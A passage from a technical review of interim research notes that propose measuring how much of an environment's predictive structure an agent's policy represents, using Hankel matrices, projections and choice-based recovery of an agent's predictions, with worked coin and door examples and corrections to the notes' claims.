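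The rank of the activation table is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary across the recorded histories, so it cannot exceed the number of units. It can include information that never affects an action, and it does not show whether the information is in a usable form. Suppose one network stores the pair (1, n), where n is the count, and another stores (1, p), where p is the chance of heads. Both tables have rank 2, and both networks can implement the counting agent, since n is negative exactly when p is below 0.5. But p is a nonlinear function of n, so only the second network's activations give the environment's predictions as weighted sums.

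*Fruit of Preterition* suggests getting a true Hankel matrix from a network by choosing a quantity f that can be read from it, such as its output or a projection of its activations, and recording f after each joined sequence uv. The matrix depends heavily on the choice of f. In the coin's case, the count n after uv is the count from v alone, plus the count from u if v contains an even number of swaps, or minus it if the number is odd. The matrix for n therefore has rank 2. The matrix for p has infinite rank, because updating p requires a division. So a network that stores p has a less compact Hankel matrix than one that stores n, even though its activations are more useful for predicting the coin.

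### Putting the rows on one scale

The environment's table and the policy's table have the same pasts, but their rows are scaled differently. Each row of the environment's table is multiplied by E(u), the probability of the past observations, and each row of the policy's table by P(u), the probability of the past actions. Boularias and Chaib-draa call the corresponding vector in a policy's running calculation the unnormalised belief.

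Rescaling rows leaves the rank unchanged, but it changes the lists of numbers over histories that the projection compares. A fair coin shows how much this matters. It has nothing to learn, so even an agent that acts at random should leave no remainder. With raw rows, it does:

| History | Environment, E(u) | Random agent, P(u) | Agent that tosses 90% of the time, P(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
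| toss, heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| toss, tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| swap | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If we project the environment's column onto the random agent's column, the remainder has 8.6% of the environment column's squared size. For the agent that prefers tossing, the figure is 39%. The two agents differ only in how often they toss, and neither has missed anything.

Dividing each row by its first entry removes the problem. This gives the system-dynamics matrix for the environment and, for the policy, the probability of future actions given the history and the future observations. In this example, every list in the table above becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), and the remainder is zero for both agents. Common histories can then be given more weight than rare ones, as long as both tables use the same weights. The elicited predictions and the activations don't need this division, because their rows already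 describe the agent after a given history.

### Actions the agent never takes

Dividing by the first entry fails when that entry is zero, which happens for every history the policy never produces. Similarly, if the joint probabilities and the policy are known, the environment's entry is J(w)/P(w), but this is 0/0 if w contains an action the agent would not take. This is the problem of coverage. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that a perfect model of the joint behaviour determines an action's outcome only where the agent takes that action with positive probability.

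An agent that always swaps produces an endless record of swaps that show nothing. The coin's bias does not appear in this record, so the joint rank falls to 1. More generally, a deterministic agent takes only one action after each history, so its record contains nothing about the other actions. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* fills these gaps with a special observation that marks a question as unanswerable. Once this observation has appeared, every later question gets the same reply. The resulting model is complete, but only for the part of the environment that the agent explores.

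The record must also include everything the agent uses to choose its actions. Suppose an agent secretly looks at the coin, then tosses it if it is heads-heavy and swaps it if it is tails-heavy. In a record of the agent's first actions, 80% of tosses land heads. But the correct entry in the environment's table is 50%, the chance of heads for anyone who has not looked.

In principle, a policy that gives every action some chance after every history leaves no gaps in the matrix, and Wiewiora recommends gathering data with such a policy. In practice, a small chance may not be enough. Wiewiora's test case has five positions in a row and two actions. "Float" moves to a neighbouring position at random and always shows 0. "Reset" returns to the first position and shows 1 only if the system was already there. The rank is 5, but the fifth dimension shows up only after long runs of floating, and an agent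 that chooses at random usually resets too soon. James and Singh had found that 30,000 steps of random actions did not give their algorithm enough evidence for a fifth core test. With 25,000 steps, Wiewiora's algorithm chose a correct set of five as its first five core tests in two runs out of five. A policy that sometimes floated up to ten times before resetting raised this to three out of five.

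The policy's table has the same problem with observations. If the environment never produces some sequence of observations, we can't see how the agent would respond to it. A tester who can feed the agent artificial records can fill this gap, and can also test histories the agent would not have produced itself.

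## Theory: projecting the environment onto the policy

Once the two tables have the same histories as rows and are on the same scale, the proposal is to project each column of the environment's table onto the policy's features of history. The coin example did this with the features of someone who believes the coin is fair. The result depends on choices that the notes don't specify, and two of the notes' mathematical claims need correcting.

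### The represented and unrepresented parts

Let H_env be the environment's table and H_π the policy's, whichever of the four candidates from the previous section that is. The singular value decomposition of H_π gives one list of weights on histories for each mode. With these lists as the columns of a matrix U, the projector is

Π = UUᵀ.

Each test is a column of H_env, so ΠH_env projects all the tests at once. If ‖H‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of H, Pythagoras gives

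‖H_env‖² = ‖ΠH_env‖² + ‖(I − Π)H_env‖².

The represented part of H_env is ΠH_env, interpreted in the notes as the environment structure that the policy's implicit model can represent. The unrepresented part is (I − Π)H_env. The captured share is ‖ΠH_env‖² / ‖H_env‖².

H_π and H_env only have to use the same histories. The columns of H_π can be future actions and those of H_env future observations, because histories index both the rows and the columns of Π.

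The notes first describe this split for any two prediction tasks in the same environment. The split is not symmetric. An agent that treats the secretly biased coin as fair captures 98.6% of that coin's three-by-three table and misses the bias mode. An agent that tracks the bias captures 100% of the fair coin's table, because its features include the fair coin's single feature.

### The capture function

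The captured share uses all modes of both tables. The notes also define a version that uses only the largest ones:

C(r, M) = ‖Π⁽ʳ⁾H⁽ᴹ⁾‖² / ‖H⁽ᴹ⁾‖².

Here Π⁽ʳ⁾ projects onto the policy's top r modes, and H⁽ᴹ⁾ is the environment's table cut down to its top M modes. C(r, M) is therefore the fraction of the environment's M largest modes that lies in the policy's r largest directions. It can also be computed one mode at a time. If σⱼ is the environment's j-th singular value and cⱼ is the squared length of the projection of its j-th list of weights on histories, then

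C(r, M) = (σ₁²c₁ + … + σ_M²c_M) / (σ₁² + … + σ_M²).

The lists have length one, so each cⱼ is between 0 and 1. The notes describe this as an exchange rate, meaning how many of one table's modes are needed to capture M of the other's. They predict that C(M, M) will be close to 1 if the two objectives are aligned, and that C(r, M) will stay small for every r if they are structurally incompatible.

### Status of the proposal

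These notes are interim, and their author, Charles Renshaw-Whitman, asks for feedback. Renshaw-Whitman's website, *Fruit of Preterition*, dates the MATS work to January 2026, under the researcher Richard Ngo. The notes were written with Claude, as was the companion note, which is not fully vetted. The only test they mention is a proof of concept on hidden Markov models, which have no actions, so it does not cover the comparison of a policy with its environment. Renshaw-Whitman describes that comparison as speculative and had not checked whether the method works when an agent's actions depend on what it sees.

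### An example with two bits

Suppose the environment has two hidden bits, b and c, and the history reveals both. The four combinations are equally likely. Test 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 if b is 1 and 0.1 if b is 0. Test 2 succeeds with probability 0.7 if c is 1 and 0.3 if c is 0. The empty test always has probability 1, so its column is constant.

| History | Empty test | Test 1 | Test 2 |
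|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, c = 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| b = 1, c = 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| b = 0, c = 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| b = 0, c = 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The squared entries of the three columns add up to 4, 1.64 and 1.16, for a total of 6.80.

Suppose a policy ignores c and goes left with probability 0.8 if b is 1 and 0.2 if b is 0. Its table has a constant column and a column that depends on b. Weighted sums of these two columns reproduce the empty test and test 1 exactly. Their closest approximation to test 2 is its average, 0.5, in every row, which has a squared size of 1. The represented part therefore has a squared size of 4 + 1.64 + 1 = 6.64, and the captured share is 6.64/6.80 = 97.6%.

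A policy that does not respond to its environment at all can also score high. If it ignores both bits, its only feature is the constant, which captures the empty test and the averages of the other two tests. That gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, or 88.2% of the total.

Centring fixes this by subtracting each test's average over histories. The empty test's column becomes zero, test 1's entries become ±0.4 and test 2's become ±0.2. The columns' squared sizes are then 0, 0.64 and 0.16, for a total of 0.80. The policy that acts on b captures 0.64/0.80 = 80% of this total, and the policy that ignores everything captures none of it.

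| The policy responds to | Uncentred share | Centred share |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 88.2% | 0% |
| b | 97.6% | 80% |
| c | 90.6% | 20% |
| whether b and c are equal | 88.2% | 0% |
| b in one choice, c in another | 100% | 100% |

The centred share equals the R² of a linear regression that predicts all the tests from the policy's features. This also explains the fourth row. A policy that goes left when the bits are equal has to use both bits, but knowing only that they are equal does not change the average of either test.

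Without centring, the capture function can be just as misleading. The largest mode of the uncentred table is almost constant over histories, so the policy that ignores both bits has C(1, 1) = 97.5% and would count as closely aligned with the environment by the notes' criterion.

With centring, the function can show something that the captured share does not. Suppose a policy makes two choices in a row. It goes left with probability 0.9 or 0.1 depending on c in the first choice, and with probability 0.6 or 0.4 depending on b in the second. The policy's larger mode is for c and its smaller one is for b, whereas the environment's larger mode is for b.

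| | Environment's first mode | Both environment modes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's first mode | 0% | 20% |
| Both policy modes | 100% | 100% |

The policy captures everything, but it takes two of its modes to capture the environment's first one.

### Weak responses count in full

The policy's singular values do not appear in Π. A policy that goes left with probability 0.51 or 0.49 depending on b therefore gets the same 80% as one that uses 0.9 and 0.1. If its slight preference depended on c instead, it would get 20%. The tables of these two nearly random policies differ by at most 0.02 in any entry.

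The companion note, *Fruit of Preterition*, cites a theorem that singular values cannot change by more than the size of the change in the table. This is correct, but it does not limit how much the projector can change. The features of the two policies above are at right angles, even though the policies have the same singular values.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose a policy ignores both bits, and someone estimates its action probabilities by counting how often it goes left. The estimates will differ slightly between the four histories. Because of these errors, three such columns and the constant will almost always span every possible list of four values, one per history, and the captured share will be 100%. Limiting r to modes that are clearly larger than the errors avoids this, so in practice the result needs to be reported with both r and the centring.

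### Which tests and histories to count

The captured share also depends on which tests are in the table, even when the policy and environment stay the same. Suppose the agent can wait, and that waiting replaces b with a fresh random bit but leaves c unchanged. Adding waits before test 2 doesn't change its column. After any wait, test 1 has probability 0.5 whatever the history, so its centred column is zero. A table with up to three waits before each test therefore counts test 2 four times and test 1 once. The total is now 0.64 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.28, and the captured share for the policy that acts on b falls from 80% to 50%. With up to fifteen waits, it falls to 20%.

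The weights on histories matter in the same way. In the original three-column table, suppose b is 1 in 90% of histories and c is still evenly split. This lowers the variance of test 1 to 0.8² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0576. The variance of test 2 is still 0.04, so the captured share is 59%.

Comparing agents requires using the same histories, tests and weights for all of them. If histories were weighted by how often each agent encounters them, two agents in the same environment would have different weights, so the same features could get different scores. No choice of weights is neutral, because the weights determine which predictions matter.

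### When the norm is infinite

One might try to avoid choosing by including every possible sequence, but then the total can be infinite. A sequence w of n symbols can be cut into a past and a future in n + 1 places, so f(w) appears n + 1 times in a Hankel matrix. The squared norm is therefore

‖H‖² = Σ (1 + |w|) f(w)²,

where |w| is the length of w and the sum runs over all sequences. Balle and colleagues use this formula to study when the sum is finite. For a source with no actions and finitely many hidden states, it is enough that no state makes the next symbol certain. The coin with heads on both sides fails this condition.

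Actions remove this guarantee. Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin with either hand, so no observation is ever certain. There are 4ᵏ action-observation sequences of k tosses, and each has probability 2⁻ᵏ given its actions, so the squared probabilities add up to 1 for every k. Multiplying this total by k + 1 and summing over all k gives infinity.

The same happens whenever there are at least as many actions as observations. With q possible observations per step, the squared probabilities for one sequence of k actions add up to at least q⁻ᵏ. With m actions there are mᵏ such sequences, so the total for length k is at least (m/q)ᵏ, which does not shrink as k grows if m ≥ q.

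A solution is to multiply each entry by the probability that an agent choosing uniformly at random would take those actions. This divides an entry for k steps by mᵏ. The squared probabilities for any one action sequence add up to at most 1, so the squares for length k now add up to at most mᵏ × m⁻²ᵏ = m⁻ᵏ. Counting the places to cut,

‖H‖² ≤ Σ (k + 1) m⁻ᵏ = (m/(m − 1))².

The bound is 4 for two actions. There is no finite bound for one action, and the environment's norm is infinite even when its observations are certain.

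If the rows are conditional predictions, as in the two-bit example, the histories need weights too. Any weights that add up to 1 work. With random-action weights on the tests, the squared norm is then at most m/(m − 1) for m actions, which is 2 for two actions. In the example with waiting, the agent has three actions, so each wait divides an entry by 3 and its square by 9. The copies of test 2 therefore add only an eighth to its squared size, even with unlimited waits, and the policy that acts on b captures 78%.

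These weights make the total finite, but they also concentrate it in short sequences. The entry for the empty past and the empty future is always 1. With ten actions, the squared norm is at most 1.23, so this one entry makes up at least 81% of it in every environment. Even with two actions, what the agent can learn may account for little of the squared norm. For the biased coin with "toss" and "swap", the weighted table has singular values of about 1.61 and 0.12. The smaller mode contains everything that can be learned about the bias from the history, but it makes up only 0.5% of the squared norm, compared with 11.5% for the coin that the observer could only watch. Centring is therefore still necessary.

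### The squared norm is not a measure of dependence

According to the notes, a chain of exact identities shows that the squared norm of a Hankel matrix equals the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) between past and future. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC. It uses a kernel, a rule for how similar two values are, to compare the joint distribution of two quantities with the distribution they would have if they were independent. If the quantities are independent, HSIC is zero for every kernel.

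The identity fails for a coin known to be fair. Its past and future tosses are independent, so HSIC is zero, but the squared norm is 2.25 for its three-by-three table and 4 for its infinite table.

Centring again repairs most of the damage. With a kernel that is 1 for identical sequences and 0 for different ones, and with pasts and futures of fixed length,

HSIC = Σ (P(uv) − P(u)P(v))²,

where the sum runs over all pasts u and futures v of those lengths. Each term is a centred prediction multiplied by the probability of the history. For one past toss and one future toss of the biased coin, the four differences are 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 twice and 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 twice. HSIC is therefore 4 × 0.0081 = 0.0324, exactly the squared singular value of the bias mode.

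*Fruit of Preterition* more carefully claims the identity only "under appropriate kernel choices", but it does not mention centring either. The kernel in the notes is f(x)f(x′), which describes each x by the single number f(x). If x is a toss of the biased coin, heads and tails both have f = 0.5, so this kernel cannot distinguish them, and HSIC would be zero even though the tosses depend on each other.

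The projection can use the policy's features only linearly, so part of the environment can be unrepresented even when the features contain everything the past reveals about the future. The notes' interpretation of the unrepresented part as the dependence between past and future that remains once the features are known is therefore too strong. For example, suppose a policy's features are a constant and n, the number of heads minus tails so far. Once n is known, the rest of the history adds no information about future tosses, but p, the chance of heads on the next toss, is not a linear function of n. After three tosses, the policy captures 95% of the variation in p and leaves 5% unrepresented.

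### Truncated tables are usually not Hankel matrices

The other claim is that keeping the top r modes of a Hankel matrix gives an error of exactly the next singular value. This is correct for matrices when the error is measured in the spectral norm, since the error's norm is the largest singular value of the omitted part. But *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) points out that the truncated matrix need not be a Hankel matrix, and recovering a smaller automaton requires one.

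A one-letter alphabet, for which f is a list of numbers, is enough to show that keeping only the largest mode of a Hankel matrix can give a matrix that is not Hankel. Let f be 1, 0, ½, 0, ¼, 0, …. With rows and columns numbered from 0, the entry in row i and column j is f(i + j). Even rows are non-zero only in even columns, and odd rows only in odd columns. Each block has rank 1, and their singular values are 4/3 and 2/3 respectively. Keeping only the larger mode replaces the odd block with zeros. The three entries with i + j = 2, which were all ½, become ½, 0 and ½, so no list f gives the new matrix.

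Adamyan, Arov and Krein solved this problem for one-letter alphabets in 1971. Their theorem, usually called the AAK theorem, applies to compact infinite Hankel matrices, which include every finite-rank Hankel matrix whose f has a finite sum of squares. For any such matrix, some Hankel matrix of rank r also achieves an error equal to the (r+1)th singular value, so requiring the approximation to be Hankel does not increase the smallest possible error in the spectral norm. The proof turns the list of numbers into a function of a complex variable. By Kronecker's theorem, the rank is the number of points where that function becomes infinite, so the task is to find the best approximation with fewer such points.

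In the example, the best rank-1 Hankel matrix has 4/3 in the corner and zeros everywhere else, which is quite different from the truncated matrix. Another method, from Balle and colleagues, writes the automaton in singular-value coordinates and then deletes the coordinates with smaller singular values. Here it gives the list 1, 0, 0, and so on.

| Approximation of rank 1 | Hankel matrix? | Spectral error | Squared size of error |
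|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated matrix | no | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| AAK: 4/3, 0, 0, … | yes | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Truncated automaton: 1, 0, 0, … | yes | 0.77 | 1.22 |

The truncated matrix misses 20% of the original table's squared size of 2.22, and the AAK matrix misses 60%. The AAK guarantee applies to the spectral norm, but the captured share and the capture function use the squared size.

*Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (Lacroce, Balle and colleagues, 2023) turns the theorem into an algorithm. For a one-letter automaton whose weights decay with string length, it finds the best smaller automaton in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. In one example, an automaton with three states has singular values of 4.67, 1.79 and 0.12, so two states are enough for a spectral error of 0.12. The 2021 paper extends the approach to trained one-letter language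 models, whose Hankel matrices may have infinite rank. Its algorithm uses finite approximations that converge to the best one.

An environment with a one-letter alphabet has only one possible action and one possible observation. There is nothing to choose or predict, so every case relevant to the proposal needs a larger alphabet.

### Larger alphabets

With several letters, the order of the letters matters, and the link to ordinary complex functions no longer holds. *Fruit of Preterition* states the AAK theorem without restricting it to one-letter alphabets and combines it with the theorem about the smallest automaton, which holds for any alphabet. In *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022), Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau look for a replacement in a 2003 theorem by Popescu about operators that do not commute. They argue that Hankel matrices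 of weighted automata meet the theorem's conditions and that a best approximation therefore exists, although nobody knew how to construct it.

One of those conditions, a limit on the size of a sum of shifted sequences, fails. The proof relies on different shifts giving orthogonal results. Shifts that add a letter do this, but the setup in Lacroce and colleagues also uses shifts that remove the last letter. Removing the last letter turns both aa and ab into a, so the two results add up to a vector of squared length 4, when the limit is 2.

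The AAK theorem's guarantee for one-letter alphabets can fail when there are two letters. For example, let f(aa) = f(bb) = 1, and let f be 0 for every other sequence. The Hankel matrix of f has rank 4 and singular values √2, √2, 1 and 1. If the theorem held here, some Hankel matrix G of rank 2 would be within a spectral distance of 1 from it, but no such G exists.

Suppose a Hankel matrix G of rank 2 had an error of at most 1. H has four independent directions on the future side, so G must send at least two independent combinations of them to zero. On those combinations H − G equals H, so H must not stretch them by more than a factor of 1. The only combinations that meet this condition are those of the columns for a and b, so both of these columns must be zero in G. Because G is a Hankel matrix, it would assign 0 to every sequence that ends in a or b, which is every sequence except the empty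 one. G therefore could not reproduce any of the 1s in the first row of H, and the error would be at least √2.

So no such G exists. A best Hankel approximation of rank 2 still exists, but its error is more than 1. In this example, the next singular value is only a lower bound on the error of a smaller automaton.

For finite tables, the known results are weaker even with one letter. Kapralov, Musco and Sheth (2025), in *Sublinear Time Low-Rank Approximation of Hankel Matrices*, prove that a Hankel matrix with a rank of order log n × log(1/ε) can approximate any n-by-n Hankel matrix with no negative eigenvalues to within a fraction ε of its norm. Finding the best Hankel approximation of a fixed rank remains hard, with efficient methods known only in special cases. Their paper summarizes the AAK theorem as showing that the truncated infinite matrix is itself Hankel. The list 1, 0, ½, 0, ¼ is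 a counterexample, and the theorem actually provides a different matrix with the same spectral error.

The Hilbert matrix, which comes from the coin with a completely unknown bias, is of this kind. It has infinite rank, but its singular values for runs of up to nine heads on each side begin 1.75, 0.34, 0.036 and 0.0025, so keeping three modes gives a relative spectral error of less than 0.2%.

The proposal's split does not need the AAK theorem, because a projection does not require either table to be a Hankel matrix. Rescaling the rows and centring the columns also remove the Hankel property, and without it we are limited in how we can interpret the capture function. The environment's top M modes are the M directions in which its predictions vary most under the chosen weights, as in a principal component analysis. These modes usually do not form the table of a simpler environment, and the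 represented part is usually not the table of a world the agent could believe it is in.

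## Theory: recovering an agent's predictions from its choices

Of the candidates for the policy's table, the table of implied predictions comes closest to the proposal's aim, but a tester cannot recover it from ordinary behaviour alone. Several results from 2025 and 2026 show how to recover it from the agent's choices. If an agent picks whichever of two plans is more likely to succeed, its choice shows which plan has the higher probability of success, and enough such comparisons determine both probabilities.

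### Either-or goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that accept goals. The agent sees the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, and the environment's rules do not change over time. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. Each subgoal must be met now, at the next step or at some later time. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

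Suppose a stiff door opens with probability p each time a robot pushes it. To find p, a tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. The robot commits to one by pressing a green or a red button, then pushes the closed door 20 times, shutting it after each success. If it pressed green, the door must open at most k times; if it pressed red, the door must open more than k times.

For p = 0.3, the chances of success are:

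| k | Green: at most k openings | Red: more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

An optimal robot presses red up to k = 5 and green from k = 6. It switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one of 20p. Here, 6/20 gives the correct value of p, 0.3. The tester only has to note which button the robot presses for each k, and the robot never has to push the door.

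Each of these goals, written out in full, is a choice among 2²⁰ (about a million) sequences of openings and failures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses only two sequences per goal: open the door r times in a row, or fail to open it 20 times in a row. With p = 0.3, an optimal robot prefers the openings up to r = 5 and the failures from r = 6, which puts p between 0.276 and 0.302. These goals are simpler to state but almost impossible to achieve. At r = 6, the robot has to compare a 0.07% chance of the openings with a 0.08% chance of the failures.

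### How competent the agent has to be

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and colleagues allow a failure rate δ. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. At δ = 0.2, the robot still has to switch at k = 6, because choosing green at k = 5 would give it only 71% of the best possible chance of success, and choosing red at k = 6 only 64%. At δ = 0.5, it may switch at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

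For n pushes, which make a goal of depth 2n + 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))).

The bound is cautious. For n = 20 and δ = 0.5, it allows an error of 0.145, although the largest possible error in the example is 0.05. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 at p = 0.3, an optimal agent needs 84 pushes, while an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 needs 840. The second agent can still contain an accurate model, but it has to maintain its low success rate on goals with 1,681 subgoals.

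Rare events are an exception. If a door opens once in a thousand pushes, 84 pushes allow an error of 0.0034, which is more than three times the door's probability of opening, so the agent can treat the door as locked.

An agent's choices reveal nothing about its predictions if its goals concern only the next state. If every action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, every choice is optimal, whatever those probabilities are. An agent that handles only such goals therefore needs no model, and no procedure can extract one from its policy.

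The proof assumes an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between green and red always has at least half the best possible chance of succeeding, so it can achieve a failure rate δ of 0.5 without knowing anything about the door.

Richens and colleagues also ran the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent planned with a model it had built from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, but the procedure used only the agent's choices. With 500 steps and goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, and it did not improve at greater depths. The remaining error probably comes from the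 agent's model, because 10,000 steps give about 100 visits to each pair of state and action, and after 100 trials the estimate of a probability of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.04.

The recovery procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such agents. Because these agents had explicit models, the experiment tests the recovery procedure, not the claim that agents trained without a model still acquire one.

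Richens and colleagues mention in passing a variant of the theorem that may matter more for the 2026 proposal than the theorem itself. The variant assumes only that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model of the environment, so the agent doesn't have to be competent. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is correct.

Even a complete set of transition probabilities can't be used to answer every counterfactual question. Suppose the robot pushes the door and it stays shut. The probabilities don't determine whether pulling would have opened it, because they give the chance of success for pushing and for pulling, but not how often both would have failed on the same occasion. Nayebi proves that, in general, no level of competence at goals of this kind is enough to answer such questions.

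### Goals about hidden states

All this assumes that the agent can see the state, and Richens and colleagues leave open what happens when it cannot. Cifuentes partly answers this question by proving that the recovery procedure still works even if every state looks the same to the agent.

This is because the goals are still about the real states and have no deadline. An agent that cannot see the door can press a button and then move at random forever. It will eventually push the door 20 times, and each push opens it with probability p. Moving at random is therefore optimal, and only the agent's first decision requires knowledge. As Cifuentes points out, the agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has, and a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

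It is hard to see how an agent could become competent in this sense. In Shaw and colleagues' two indistinguishable POMDPs, a goal about hidden states can require different choices in each, yet the agent could never learn which one it is in. Goals about observations avoid this problem, but the theorem no longer holds for them. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose observations are always the same can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states, and leaves open which transitions one could recover in less extreme cases.

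Nayebi also works with goals about observations, but recovers the predictive state instead of the hidden transitions. Nayebi describes two other 2026 extensions, by Khetarpal and colleagues and by Harwood and colleagues, as limited to fully observed environments.

### Bets on tests

In Nayebi's setup, the tester names a test and the agent bets on whether it will succeed. The test's actions are then carried out in the environment, and the agent wins if its bet was right. The bet does not affect the environment.

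The regret of a bet is the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up. Take the earlier coin, with biases 0.8 and 0.2, after one head. The test "toss heads" has probability 0.68. Betting on heads wins with probability 0.68 and betting against it with probability 0.32, so the wrong bet has a regret of 1 − 0.32/0.68 = 0.53. If the agent makes the wrong bet only some of the time, with probability w, its regret is 0.53w. In general, for a test whose probability is a distance m from one half,

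regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

The factor after w increases with m, so a wrong bet adds the most regret on lopsided tests and almost none on tests that are nearly even. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about lopsided tests. For example, suppose the average regret is 0.02 and half of all draws of a history and a test have a margin m of at least 0.25. On those draws, the average probability of the wrong bet is at most 0.02/(0.5 × 0.667) = 6%.

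This is an average over whatever histories and tests the tester draws, whereas the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal. A limit on the average is much easier to check, but an agent can meet it while failing a few tests completely.

### Why fair bets are not enough

Such a bet shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. Combining bets on many different tests sometimes narrows down the value. For example, after one head, a bet on two more heads in a row is also worth taking, since the probability of that outcome is 0.52.

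Nayebi proves that an agent's predictions cannot always be recovered from its choices. The counterexample amounts to a coin that has heads on both sides with probability r, and otherwise has tails on both sides. Before the first toss, every test has probability 0, 1 − r, r or 1, because all tosses give the same result. If r is above one half, an optimal agent bets on any event that includes the all-heads sequence and against any event that does not. Optimal agents therefore make the same bets on every test for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, although one gives heads a probability of 60% and the other 90%.

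### Threshold bets

The solution is to have the agent choose between the test and a lottery that wins with a known probability λ. If the agent maximises its chance of winning, it takes the test whenever its estimate of the test's probability is above λ, so the value of λ at which it switches to the lottery equals that estimate.

Nayebi uses K lotteries with evenly spaced winning probabilities of 1/(2K), 3/(2K) and so on, and estimates the test's probability as the fraction of lotteries over which the agent chooses the test. If the agent's choices are randomized, the estimate is its average probability of choosing the test. With K = 10, the lotteries have winning probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. After one head, an agent that knows the coin chooses the test over the seven lotteries from 0.05 to 0.65, so the estimate is 0.7, compared with a true probability of 0.68.

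If the average regret over all these bets is δ, the theorem limits the mean squared error of the estimates:

mean squared error ≤ 2δ + 1/(4K²).

The second term comes from the gaps between lotteries. With ten lotteries and no regret, the mean squared error is at most 0.0025, so the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. A regret of just 0.01 raises these limits to 0.0225 and 0.15. Adding more lotteries then helps little, since even infinitely many would only lower the limit on the typical error to 0.14.

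The estimates are this sensitive because mistakes near the switching point reduce expected reward only slightly. For example, three agents might each see one head. The first treats the coin as fair, the second knows its possible biases, and the third wrongly believes they are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Biases the agent assumes | Its chance of heads | Estimate from ten bets | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
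| none | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.024 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.009 |

The third agent makes one wrong choice out of ten. It prefers the test to the lottery at 0.75, so it loses 9% of its chance of winning that bet, but less than 1% on average over all ten. The first agent has learned nothing from the toss, yet its average regret is only 2.4%. An average regret of a few percent on threshold bets is therefore not low enough to show that an agent has learned anything.

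### The recovered table

If the tester repeats the bets for many histories and tests, the estimates form a table with the same rows and columns as the environment's system-dynamics matrix. For the agent that knows the coin, ten lotteries give:

| History \ test | swap | toss heads | toss tails | swap, toss heads | toss heads twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| heads | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
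| tails | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| heads, then swap | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

This can serve as H_π in the projection without any rescaling.

The true table has rank 2, but rounding has raised the rank of this one to 3, with singular values 2.76, 0.61 and 0.04. Each of the 20 entries is off by at most 0.05, so rounding can change a singular value by at most 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22. Only the third singular value is small enough to be entirely rounding error, so the projection should use the first two modes.

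The projection measures whether an agent's predictions vary with the right features of history, while the regret measures whether they have the right values. Among the other agents, the one that treats the coin as fair has a table with constant columns, so its centred captured share is 0%. The agent that assumes biases of 0.9 and 0.1 predicts heads with probabilities 0.5, 0.82, 0.18 and 0.18 after these four histories. The correct values are 0.5, 0.68, 0.32 and 0.32, which are a linear function of the agent's. Its centred captured share is therefore 100% before rounding, even though most of its predictions are wrong.

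The accuracy guarantee is also weakest for agents that fail to represent part of their environment, which are the agents the proposal most needs it for. These agents have higher regret, so Nayebi's theorem guarantees little about their tables. If an agent's regret is very low on all the tests, its table is nearly the environment's, and little remains unrepresented. An agent's table is still a fair record of its own predictions if it bets consistently, as in the variant that Richens and colleagues describe, but consistency is an additional assumption. A tester can check part of it by looking for agents that turn down a lottery and then accept a worse one.

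### Recovering the update operators

A table covers only the histories and tests that the tester tried. To predict anything else, the tester needs the update operators, which are the matrices that turn one predictive state into the next. Nayebi shows how to recover these operators from threshold bets if the environment has a finite linear dimension d and the tester already has a set of core tests.

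For the coin, the state is (1, p), where p is now the chance of heads on the next toss. The interesting part of the update for heads is the probability of two heads in a row, which must have the form a + bp. Two histories are enough to find a and b. Before any toss and after one head, the true values give

0.34 = a + 0.5b and 0.52 = a + 0.68b,

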